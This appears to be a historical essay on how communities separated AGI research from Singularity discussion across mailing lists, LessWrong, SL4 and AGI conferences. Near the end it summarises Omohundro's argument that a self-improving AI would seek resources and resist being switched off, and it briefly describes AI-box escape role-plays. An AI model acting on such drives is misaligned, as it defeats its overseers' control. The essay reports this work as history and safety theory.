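# Artificial General Intelligence Research and Singularity Discussion: How Communities Divided Them, and at What Cost

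## What AGI and the Singularity mean, and why they were discussed together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and solve problems across the range of tasks humans can. The Singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee. For decades many of the same people have discussed both, often in the same places. Since the late 1990s some of them have tried to separate the subjects through mailing-list rules, separate conferences and new names for institutes. They wanted to discuss how to design and test a general intelligence without also discussing human extinction, politics or nanotechnology. Others objected that anyone who builds such a machine should think about what it will do.

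### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI is AI for one task or a small set of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who helped to found AGI as a field, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still updates, that AI began with the goal of building a thinking machine. He says the field moved towards special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. He also reports that many of his colleagues regard AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from what the rest of the field now does.

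Wang and Goertzel describe AGI research as treating intelligence as a general-purpose capability that can carry over to fundamentally new areas. Researchers disagree about how general it has to be. On the most familiar reading, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve. On a more mathematical reading, it can solve every computable problem. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, meets that standard in theory, but no computer can run it. Wang's system, NARS, fits a looser reading, on which an AGI can try any problem it can represent but may not solve it. A machine could be an AGI in this last sense and still do most jobs worse than a competent adult.

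Researchers are still trying to settle the question by measurement. Fortune (2026) described a new attempt by Google DeepMind and an earlier one led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks's team divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, following a standard psychological model of human abilities, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model it tested in 2025, a score of 57%. Stronger models have come out since, and people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

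### Where the term came from

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, described its origin to Luke Muehlhauser in 2013, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Around 2002, Goertzel was editing a book of chapters by people aiming at general intelligence. His working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. In the abstract of the book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had so far had no name and a very low profile.

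Goertzel's other accounts differ a little. His August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, also credits Legg, and explains why they didn't use "strong AI", the term the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. It implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a computer could really have a mind. By 2020 Goertzel was less sure whom to credit. In a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published by AI Podcast Clips as *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said that the suggestion came from either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Voss told an interviewer for Intel that the three of them chose the term together.

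None of them was the first to use "artificial general intelligence", as Goertzel later learned. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The paper is about arms races, and it also discusses molecular manufacturing and the Singularity. So the earliest use of the term that Goertzel knows of comes from a discussion of the wider questions that some AGI forums later ruled out.

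### Three accounts of the Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so the worry about control was part of the argument from the beginning. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but people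 still use his argument.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" the common name for what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that the technological means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word to mark a limit on foresight, a point beyond which people would have to discard their existing models of how the world works. He listed four ways to get there: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense, but Vinge considered superhuman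 intelligence essential to the Singularity, however it arose. He noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier, but thought von Neumann had in mind only ordinary progress, which would bring just a glut of riches.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Computer chips, internet speeds, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans had all improved exponentially, and he extended such trends to arrive at a date of 2045, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong.

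### Which of them needs AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), complained that people were mashing different ideas about the Singularity into "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. In the bold version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. These claims don't depend on AGI, which is one of the inventions the curves are supposed to predict.

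Vinge's *event horizon* school argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the bold version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do, just as you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know its next move. This school does require greater-than-human intelligence, but Yudkowsky lists brain-computer interfaces as well as AI as possible sources of it.

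*Intelligence explosion* is the view of Good and of Yudkowsky himself that smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter minds. Yudkowsky's example, which again involves no AGI, is people with brain-computer interfaces designing the next generation of those interfaces. In the bold version, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

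Suppose each improvement leads to an average of *k* further improvements, so that the threshold is *k* = 1. Below it, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in all. If *k* is 0.9, that makes ten before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the process keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements for each one at the start. The value of *k* doesn't determine how long a round lasts, and the effects on the world would be very different if rounds took a week than if they took ten years. Yudkowsky expects fast rounds because he also assumes that progress will run on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons, an assumption that brings his bold claim close to requiring AI. The research group Forethought has since divided the feedback into loops with different delays. A round of software improvement takes as long as training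 a new model. A round of improvement in chip production can mean building new factories, so an explosion that depended on it would start later and move more slowly.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their bold claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the period after it is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that smarter minds would not change the pace of progress, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. An objection to "the Singularity" may therefore apply to one school but not the others. He also listed, with some irritation, a fourth meaning he kept encountering in public, which was that crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge thing to happen and it is all "geek religion".

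### AGI without a Singularity, and the reverse

A machine that could learn any job a person can would be an AGI even if it thought at a tenth of human speed and cost more per hour than the people it would replace. Vinge allowed for something like this when he said that a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware would think slowly. Such a machine might do some AI research, but with *k* below 1 its improvements would dwindle, and the economy could take decades to absorb it.

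Vinge wrote that if people can build a human equivalent, there is little doubt that they can build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. Gubrud gave a more concrete argument. A machine that merely matched a human would not tire, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years, so matching human intelligence probably means exceeding human capability. These are good reasons to expect rapid change after AGI, but they are additional premises about the cost of hardware and the returns to research, and a person can reject them and still build AGI.

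The reverse case, a Singularity without AGI, is what Vinge called Intelligence Amplification. For example, interfaces might let a team of scientists think together far better than any unaided person could, and the team might start by designing a better interface. That would be superhuman intelligence improving itself, even though no machine involved was generally intelligent on its own. Vinge thought this would be much easier to achieve than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Three decades later he seems to have been wrong, since AI has advanced much further than anything that enhances brains directly.

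### Why the two were discussed together anyway

In the 1990s much of the conversation took place on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and they discussed AI, the Singularity and much else on the same list. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records the exchange. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list. Hanson organised it because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to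 examine it critically. People who later split off narrower lists had much the same complaint.

The overlap in people went well beyond one list. By 2013 Goertzel chaired the AGI conference series, was vice chairman of Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit, and advised MIRI and Singularity University. He knew some contributors to his AGI book, including Voss, from what he called the transhumanist and singularitarian world. Bruce Klein, who organised the first AGI workshop with him in 2006, was a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI was a good way to achieve it.

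Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he realised at that workshop how many AI researchers were privately interested in AGI but kept quiet to protect their reputations. He does not blame futurists for that fear, and the failure of earlier grand AI projects may explain much of it. But a young field seeking funding and academic standing had reason to worry about being seen as a geek religion.

### Boundary-work

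Such a field is likely to turn next to what sociologists call boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, uses the term for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some other activity as non-science. He asked how scientists draw that line in practice and what they gain by it, setting aside the old philosophical question of what makes science different from everything else.

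One of his examples comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that a trained examiner could judge a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The public regarded George Combe, their leading local advocate, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies said that his religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular audiences because no expert would back him. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds beforehand, and told his listeners to observe nature for themselves. But Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists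 later absorbed some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of them.

The anatomists were largely right about phrenology. They were also defending their authority, and probably hoped to avoid a quarrel with the Church over a theory that traced piety to the size of a brain organ. Gieryn did not reduce one motive to the other or accuse the scientists of bad faith. He thought boundary-work was most likely when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, exclude rivals within its own ranks, or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work. He expected it between specialties within a science as well as between science and non-science. On this view, a moderator who moves talk of extinction to another mailing list may have a sound practical reason, such as keeping a technical thread readable, and may also be sparing the thread's participants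 awkward questions about what they are building.

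## Mailing lists and forums that ruled topics in or out

In the late 1990s anyone who wanted to take a subject off a crowded mailing list could set up a new list on a service such as onelist.com. Mitchell Porter did so around September 1998, when Hanson organised an open discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians list. Over the next twenty years people from the same circle kept founding lists and forums and writing rules about what belonged on each, and these rules usually differed.

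### Achieving superintelligence and surviving it

Porter was answering a subscriber called den Otter, who had argued that people should prepare for the Singularity by watching nanotechnology, AI, implants and similar technologies, and by getting rich enough to set up a research facility of their own. Porter called his new list "superint". It was for discussing minds, brains and intelligence, natural or artificial, and above all what superintelligence is and how people might achieve it. (Superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly every field.)

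In reply, den Otter (*Singularity mailing list*, 1998) recommended a companion list, "transtopia", for practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it. He thought it would supplement the "more technical approach" of superint well. He said people could also use transtopia to discuss the other topics in its description, since they were all interconnected.

Porter gave his list a focus, and den Otter pointed people with other interests to another place, but neither man banned anything. Their division looks a lot like the later one between AGI research and discussion of its consequences, except that Porter also wanted natural intelligence on the technical side, so someone with a plan for enhancing human brains would have fit in on superint.

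### Yudkowsky's practical list

The rules that Yudkowsky (1999) published in *LIST: Singularitarians* were much stricter. He was 19, and he wanted a list for people who were trying to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He announced it on 5 April and planned to open it on 11 April. (In the charter he wrote "Sunday, March 11th", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, repeats the March date. But 11 March 1999 was a Thursday, and 11 April was a Sunday.)

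Yudkowsky regarded the Extropians list as the parent of the new list and admired it at its best. But people kept complaining that its subscribers said too little about what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts. He designed the new list to attract people with money, influence or skill, and hoped for internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He expected to relax his standard of dedication to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

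Because of that aim, he barred subscribers from discussing techniques of personal improvement, philosophy, ethics, morality, or whether a future is desirable in principle. He also ruled out any question that didn't reflect an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal, which excluded most of what people say about the Singularity. He called these questions entirely legitimate and referred them to the Extropians list.

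He made a narrow exception for ethics. A subscriber could briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal for immediate action, or mention a moral principle as a good thing to popularise. Other subscribers were not supposed to argue at length about whether an ethical objection was sound.

In 1999, purely technical discussion was hardly more welcome than philosophy. Yudkowsky suggested tags for the subject lines of posts, such as business, popularisation, projects and requests for resources. He combined technology with business in one tag, "TECH/BUSI", and noted that technology had no tag of its own. A subscriber could ask about the immediate business potential of some technology, or comment on Webmind, the system that Goertzel's company Intelligenesis was building. A long exchange about how a mind might learn, with no project attached, had no obvious place, and neither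 did one about the ethics of building a general intelligence.

People who wanted to express a broader opinion could post an article, even one on general strategy. Someone could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange had to end there. Anyone with more to say could move to the Extropians list, or write a counter-article of equal quality and wait at least a week before posting it. Yudkowsky modelled these rules on a scientific journal that prints responses to its articles.

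He enforced the rules mainly by choosing the members. He approved each subscription himself, and he asked applicants he didn't know to send their intended first post or some other evidence that they belonged. He did not check messages before they went out, but he promised to remove anyone who could not spell, reason or stay on topic, with a "gentle referral" to the Extropians. He was less consistent about topics, saying in one passage that he would "actually enforce the topic rules" and in another that he would not enforce topic discipline strictly. Established posters could treat the topic list as a suggestion. Subscribers could also argue normally about any Singularity topic too sensitive for public discussion, even one the rules otherwise excluded.

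Four days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, answered questions from people who wondered whether they would be shut out. He was thinking of sending the Extropians a weekly summary, without names or proprietary ideas. He would accept members who never posted, provided they wanted to help bring about the Singularity or were working on it and needed help. He excluded people who were merely curious. He thought they might help a little more by joining the list than by reading only the summary, but their presence would make other members less willing to share proprietary ideas, and he judged the second effect to be larger. He defended the spelling requirement partly as a quick test of competence, and excused non-native speakers from it.

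The members first heard in September 1999 about a document Yudkowsky was then calling "Creating the Singularity". On 1 January 2000 he posted it under the title "The Plan to Singularity" to them, to the Extropians and to a list called transhuman. By September he had marked large parts of it obsolete, because he had co-founded the Singularity Institute in July and changed his mind about AI strategy. According to Timelines, he also realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

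That makes his ban on moral philosophy look worse in hindsight. He had set up a list for hastening superintelligence and asked its members not to discuss at length a subject he would soon find he had been wrong about. The investors and researchers he hoped to recruit would have had to go elsewhere to hear someone raise the problem. The ban can't explain his own mistake, though, since he was free to argue about morality with the Extropians and evidently did not see the problem there either.

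### SL4 and the preference for advanced topics

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, was far broader. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale he had devised for how startling people find ideas about the future. Subscribers discussed transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

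The list was about five weeks old when a subscriber posted a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. He feared that individuals could use these technologies to release self-copying machines or organisms that nobody could recall. Under the 1999 rules, a subscriber would have had to tie the article to an immediate choice or send it to the Extropians.

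Greg A (2000) replied to it on SL4 three weeks later, in *washington post article*. He ran a company called Fact Technologies and proposed to address the danger with the kind of technology it was developing. He wanted to extend humanity's control of the universe through successive waves of automation, while restraining their growth enough to preserve "our essential humanity". As a working example of such social automation, he recommended a voicemail service that he rated about as competent as a high-school intern.

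People also used SL4 for technical work. In April 2002 subscribers received an announcement of a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", Yudkowsky's paper on how a general intelligence might be put together. Subscribers also reported on AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI that tries to talk its way out of confinement and another plays the gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. These experiments are hard to classify as either AGI research or Singularity discussion, because they concern both how a system might behave and whether its makers could contain it.

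Yudkowsky wanted to keep elementary discussion off the SL4 mailing list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an invitation to the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. He warned that he might moderate the chat as well as the email, and explained that SL4 was usually for advanced topics rather than "rehashing the basics". He still had good relations with the older community, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for the chat.

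The web directory Curlie quotes what appears to be the list's test for posts, which required at least one of four virtues: intelligence, fun, importance and future shock. The test reflected the kind of reader Yudkowsky wanted but put almost no limit on subject matter, so a message about nanotechnology could pass as easily as a proposal for a learning algorithm.

SL4 faded as its subscribers moved to blogs. In March 2011 a long-time reader proposed closing it, and followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active. After that, the reader said, only spam arrived. The same person remembered the old discussions as repetitive and under-moderated, although the list's founder had wanted to avoid rehashing the basics. Another former reader had preferred to comment on the blog Overcoming Bias because many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing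 list. The inconvenience of subscribing may have contributed more to SL4's decline than its rules did.

### One list for AGI and one for the Singularity

Goertzel made the clearest attempt to divide the two subjects in 2004, when he started one mailing list for AGI and another for the Singularity.

In an undated post written years later, Goertzel says that John Rose helped him moderate the AGI list, while Giulio Prisco and Amara Angelica, from Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, moderated the Singularity list. The arrangement suited the lists' subjects, since KurzweilAI's readers already followed the whole range of technologies that Kurzweil wrote about.

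Goertzel distinguished the AGI and Singularity lists only by subject, not by whether a discussion was technical or conceptual. AGI raises conceptual questions, such as what counts as general intelligence, and some questions about the Singularity, such as how fast a self-improving system could get better, need technical premises for a serious answer. Friendly AI, an early name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself, clearly fits both lists, and subscribers to the Singularity list were arguing about it around 2006.

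Goertzel's arrangement also differed from Yudkowsky's in who ran the list for the unwanted topic. Yudkowsky had sent people who wanted to talk about ethics back to a list that others ran. Goertzel founded both of his lists and helped run them, so subscribers who moved from one to the other still had him as a host. Joining both was free, and for someone interested in both subjects the division may have meant little more than having two folders of email.

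Both lists were still running when Goertzel wrote his post, though he had not looked after them closely. The page for joining or leaving them had been on another website that went offline years earlier, and he was finally putting up a new one. He conceded that mailing lists mattered less than they once had, but thought they were still useful because social networks come and go, while email would probably last.

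That was a good forecast, at least for the AGI list. Twenty years after Goertzel founded it, the list was hosted on Topicbox and its subscribers were arguing about the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Grossberg, who had been working on neural networks since 1957, objected that the prize had gone to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for models they had not discovered. The argument had spread to the AGI list from a computational neuroscience list.

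James Bowery, a subscriber, then asked how Grossberg's own model, Adaptive Resonance Theory, avoids overfitting, in which a system memorises its examples instead of finding the pattern behind them. Grossberg explained that the network compares each input with an expectation it has already learned. It learns from the input if the match is close enough, and otherwise searches for a better category or creates a new one. A setting called vigilance determines how close the match must be. High vigilance produces specific categories, such as a frontal view of your mother's face, while low vigilance produces general ones, such as any human face.

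The list existed for questions like this, but the same thread also covered credit for past discoveries, the energy consumption of computers and the money to be made. Another participant, Dorian Aur, contrasted the brain's 20 watts with the 1.3 megawatts of a typical supercluster. Grossberg suggested that Google, Meta or another rich company should pay to put his models on chips, and that the first group to do it might become very rich. A discussion could turn to who would build such systems and what they would gain even if nobody mentioned the Singularity.

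Restricting discussion to AGI did not keep out eccentric theories either. A visitor from LessWrong was dismayed to find Goertzel repeatedly replying to one subscriber with such a theory. The subscriber thought that if neurons could connect only in mathematically reasonable ways, almost the only difference between a newborn and an AGI would be a knowledge of physics.

### LessWrong's ban with an end date

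When Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, he used the About page to ask visitors not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April. The stated reason was "to prevent topic drift" while the community was getting established. LessWrong was to be about rationality, meaning the habits of thought that help people form true beliefs and make good decisions.

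Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson started in 2006, had already drifted toward the Singularity. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who also wrote for the blog, debated there at length whether a self-improving AI could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. By February 2009, Yudkowsky thought the blog had spent too much time on the Singularity and too little on rationality. LessWrong grew out of his posts there, and without some rule against it, its first members would probably have continued the same argument.

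He postponed the two subjects rather than referring them to another forum, and members enforced the ban on one another with some amusement. They spoke of "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". One member answered a request for unusual beliefs with a list of disagreements about AI, including the view that the computer is a terrible metaphor for the brain. Another thanked the member for disagreeing but asked that the thread go no further, saying that people could list disagreements about AI all day without getting closer to the point of the original post.

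Other cases were harder. One member asked whether the ban covered Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb's problem, a being usually called Omega predicts your choice almost perfectly and fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending on that prediction. Omega is effectively a superintelligence, but philosophers use the puzzle to study rational choice, which was what LessWrong was for.

Members also discussed what to do when the ban ran out. One suggested a sister site for AGI and the Singularity, running on the same software. Newcomers there would be expected to know the material on LessWrong, but LessWrong newcomers would not need to know the sister site's. Another objected that people on the main site would still be unable to mention AGI in a reply even when it was highly relevant. Someone else proposed relaxing the ban enough to allow AI as an example in discussions of rationality while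 still excluding posts about AI for its own sake.

The most flexible proposal would have let writers flag posts and comments by topic, and let readers hide any flag they chose. Replies would inherit the flag of the comment they answered. The suggested flags included Friendly AI, libertarian politics, the idea that we live in a simulation, and discussion of the site itself. People with no interest in AI could have avoided it without anyone deciding for them what was off topic. The system would still have depended on writers labelling their posts honestly, as Yudkowsky's tags had in 1999.

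LessWrong was more closely tied to AI than the ban suggests. In April 2003 Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the Singularity Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. His later essays for Overcoming Bias seem to have grown out of that plan. In its account of 2009, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first discovered it there.

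For LessWrong's first few months, Yudkowsky asked users not to mention AGI, although he hoped the site's readers would end up working on it. I. J. Good's question of control was still unresolved, and an institute that wants careful thinkers has a sensible reason to teach careful thinking first. Gieryn would also have recognised the advantage of introducing people to a respectable general subject first. The ban is hard to call concealment, since Yudkowsky had announced it publicly and set a date for its end.

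The subjects came back after April. In March 2010 Wei Dai, the founder of everything-list, directed its members who were interested in the Singularity to LessWrong. The list was for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist, but in *everything-list and the Singularity* Dai reported a very strong correlation between interest in that idea and interest in the Singularity. Two of the three authors he had cited in the list's original charter had since become involved with the Singularity Institute or its conference, and many people at the institute had been following the list for years.

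### Technical discussion moves out again

After AI returned as a topic on LessWrong, there was not much discussion of engineering. When the site was about five years old, a commenter in *Why wouldn't this be a great place to discuss AGI?* had seen very little "nuts and bolts AI discussion" there. The commenter had expected people focused tightly on Friendly AI to be interested in how someone might actually build it, and did not think changing their minds was worth the time.

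In 2014, *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* introduced an email group for research-level discussion of Friendly AI and AGI, especially highly technical or mathematical discussion. The suggested topics included decision theory, logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical statement not yet proved or disproved), and the "Löbian obstacle" (a difficulty an AI faces in proving that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does). The organiser invited everyone who wanted to take part in the research, and specifically mentioned people from MIRI and from two academic centres for the study of existential risk, at Oxford and Cambridge.

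When asked why the technical discussion could not happen on LessWrong, the organiser gave several reasons. The site had little of it, technical posts might get lost among the rest, and some possible contributors didn't read LessWrong. Judging by votes, the organiser said, at least five readers also seemed to think that technical discussion didn't belong there, but another member objected that this read too much into the votes. The proposal to move technical AI discussion elsewhere because other topics left it too little room came five years after members had kept AI off the site, in 2009, to make room for rationality.

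A member soon pointed out that a similar group, for decision theory, already existed but had gone dormant. The organiser had never heard of it, and replied that decision theory was too narrow anyway. The new group was to cover everything from choosing the right goals for an AI to keeping it stable when its hardware fails. As the exchange shows, small specialist lists can go dormant so quietly that the next founder doesn't know there is one to revive.

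The organiser had not explicitly excluded any topic, but was immediately asked about the danger that a hobbyist might read the group's results and build an AI that went out of control. One commenter thought the risk was tiny, because the research on LessWrong was about how to constrain an AI and keep its decisions consistent as it modified itself, and didn't explain how to build one. Another replied that the danger came from small steps accumulating over decades. This commenter argued that nobody could stop progress, but that researchers could choose which steps came early and should prefer those that made a good outcome more likely.

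A sceptic thought all this absurdly premature and compared it to Ernest Rutherford trying to direct how his discoveries would eventually be used in weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than the sceptic intended, because only 34 years passed between Rutherford's description of the atomic nucleus in 1911 and the United States' use of nuclear weapons in 1945.

The organiser accepted that the group would eventually need ground rules on what was safe to publish, and presumed that only selected people would see the rest. But the benefits seemed to far outweigh the risks, because more people needed to work on the problem and most of the group's readers would be people trying to make AI safe. Yudkowsky had restricted membership in 1999 partly to protect business ideas, whereas this organiser was considering a restriction on a technical mathematics list to protect the world. To decide what members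 could post, the organiser would have had to judge what a stranger might do with it.

In 2018 the team that ran LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making powerful AI systems act as people intend. This separated researchers from the general public without separating their subjects. Anyone could read the forum, but only approved members could post there directly. Their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. Newcomers could therefore join the discussion on LessWrong, while readers of the Alignment Forum saw only what members had written or chosen to promote. This kept posts from getting lost, a problem that had troubled the organiser in 2014, and nobody had to decide whether a post about the effects of AI was technical enough. AI has since become one of the main subjects of LessWrong.

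Some Reddit moderators have excluded people because of their opinions. r/singularity covers AI, human enhancement and the future in general, and its members include both enthusiasts and people who fear the technology. The founders of r/accelerate wanted an alternative for enthusiasts, and by 2025 its moderators were banning people who campaigned to slow AI down. Members can discuss engineering and the fate of civilisation in the same thread, so long as they favour rapid progress. People who think extinction is likely and want to halt development are unwelcome, whatever they want to discuss.

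The table shows how far the line had moved by 2018.

| Year | Forum | What belonged there | What belonged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | superint | How to achieve superintelligence | Preparing for the Singularity |
| 1999 | Singularitarian list | Practical projects and immediate choices | Speculation, philosophy and ethics |
| 2000 | SL4 | Advanced discussion of AI and the future | The basics |
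| 2004 | Goertzel's AGI list | AGI | The Singularity |
| 2009 | LessWrong, until the end of April | Rationality | Both AGI and the Singularity |
| 2014 | Friendly AI group | Research-level, often mathematical work | General discussion |
| 2018 | Alignment Forum | Posts by approved members | Open discussion, on LessWrong |

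## Separate conferences and institutes with overlapping members

Goertzel's two mailing lists separated the subjects, but not necessarily the people who discussed them. Conferences and institutes could have separated the people too, because they need money and staff, and few people can travel to every meeting that interests them. AGI researchers held their own workshop in 2006 and then an annual conference, while the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) ran an annual Singularity Summit. Many of the same people organised or spoke at both series, though the audiences were less alike.

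### A conference open to any method

Goertzel and Klein ran the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that their motives were partly financial. He had asked Klein to raise money for his AGI research. Klein had no success with investors for a while and decided that fundraising would be easier if AGI in general had a higher profile. They made the workshop free so that the right people would come, and paid for it out of their own limited funds, mostly Klein's.

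The workshop's programme was technical. Speakers discussed AGI in general and how a machine could connect relationships between words to the world outside language, according to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006). The proceedings, as listed in dblp's *AGI 2006*, include Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions of intelligence and a comparison of four AGI designs.

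Most AI researchers thought the goal was remote. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the unpublished results. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Someone with a design for a general intelligence had little reason to expect a patient hearing at such a conference.

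Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, told subscribers to the SL4 list that the first full conference, AGI-08, would be "in the main a technical research conference", though anyone interested was welcome. In September, Klein (2007) posted the call for papers, *CFP*, to the same list. So the organisers were looking for contributors to a technical conference among people who had spent seven years discussing superintelligence and existential risk.

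AGI-08 took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. The organisers accepted 49 of 66 papers submitted, and more than 130 people attended, according to the event's website, AGI Conference's *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)* (2008).

In his call, Klein invited symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary, robotic and mathematical work, combinations of these, and approaches the organisers had never heard of. Goertzel thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method, and he wanted to separate them. Hutter brought a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Paul Rosenbloom had worked on Soar, a long-running attempt to model all of human cognition in one program, and Selmer Bringsjord built systems on formal logic. They disagreed about nearly everything except the aim. The series' neutrality about how to build an AGI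 did not extend to whether to build one.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in May 2008. Goertzel described the conferences as his own project and the journal as Pei Wang's. Wang chose to publish a few good papers instead of many, and in 2013 Muehlhauser told Goertzel that the journal seemed to have been quiet for most of its history. Goertzel thought it needed to be listed in the Science Citation Index, because many academics get university credit only for papers in journals listed there. He had put his own time into the conferences because people could make contacts there that they could not make through a journal.

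### Wider questions at the edge of the programme

After the main AGI-08 conference, the organisers held a workshop on the social, cultural, ethical and futurological implications of AGI. According to AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications*, people at futurist conferences already discussed these implications but did not always know the technical details, so the organisers wanted to have the same discussion among people who had just heard the technical papers. More than 60 people attended, nearly half as many as at the main conference.

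One of the speakers was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose talk, "The Basic AI Drives", presented what became one of the best-known arguments in AI safety. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI with almost any goal would tend to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to achieve its goal. If a machine's only goal is to win at chess, for example, it has a reason to obtain more computing power, which would help it win, and to stop anyone switching it off, since it can't win games while it is off. It would have these reasons even if nobody had given it a desire for power or survival. Because this argument is about how AGI systems would behave, it could have gone in the main programme. In the proceedings, however, the editors put the workshop papers in a separate section at the back, as dblp's listing shows.

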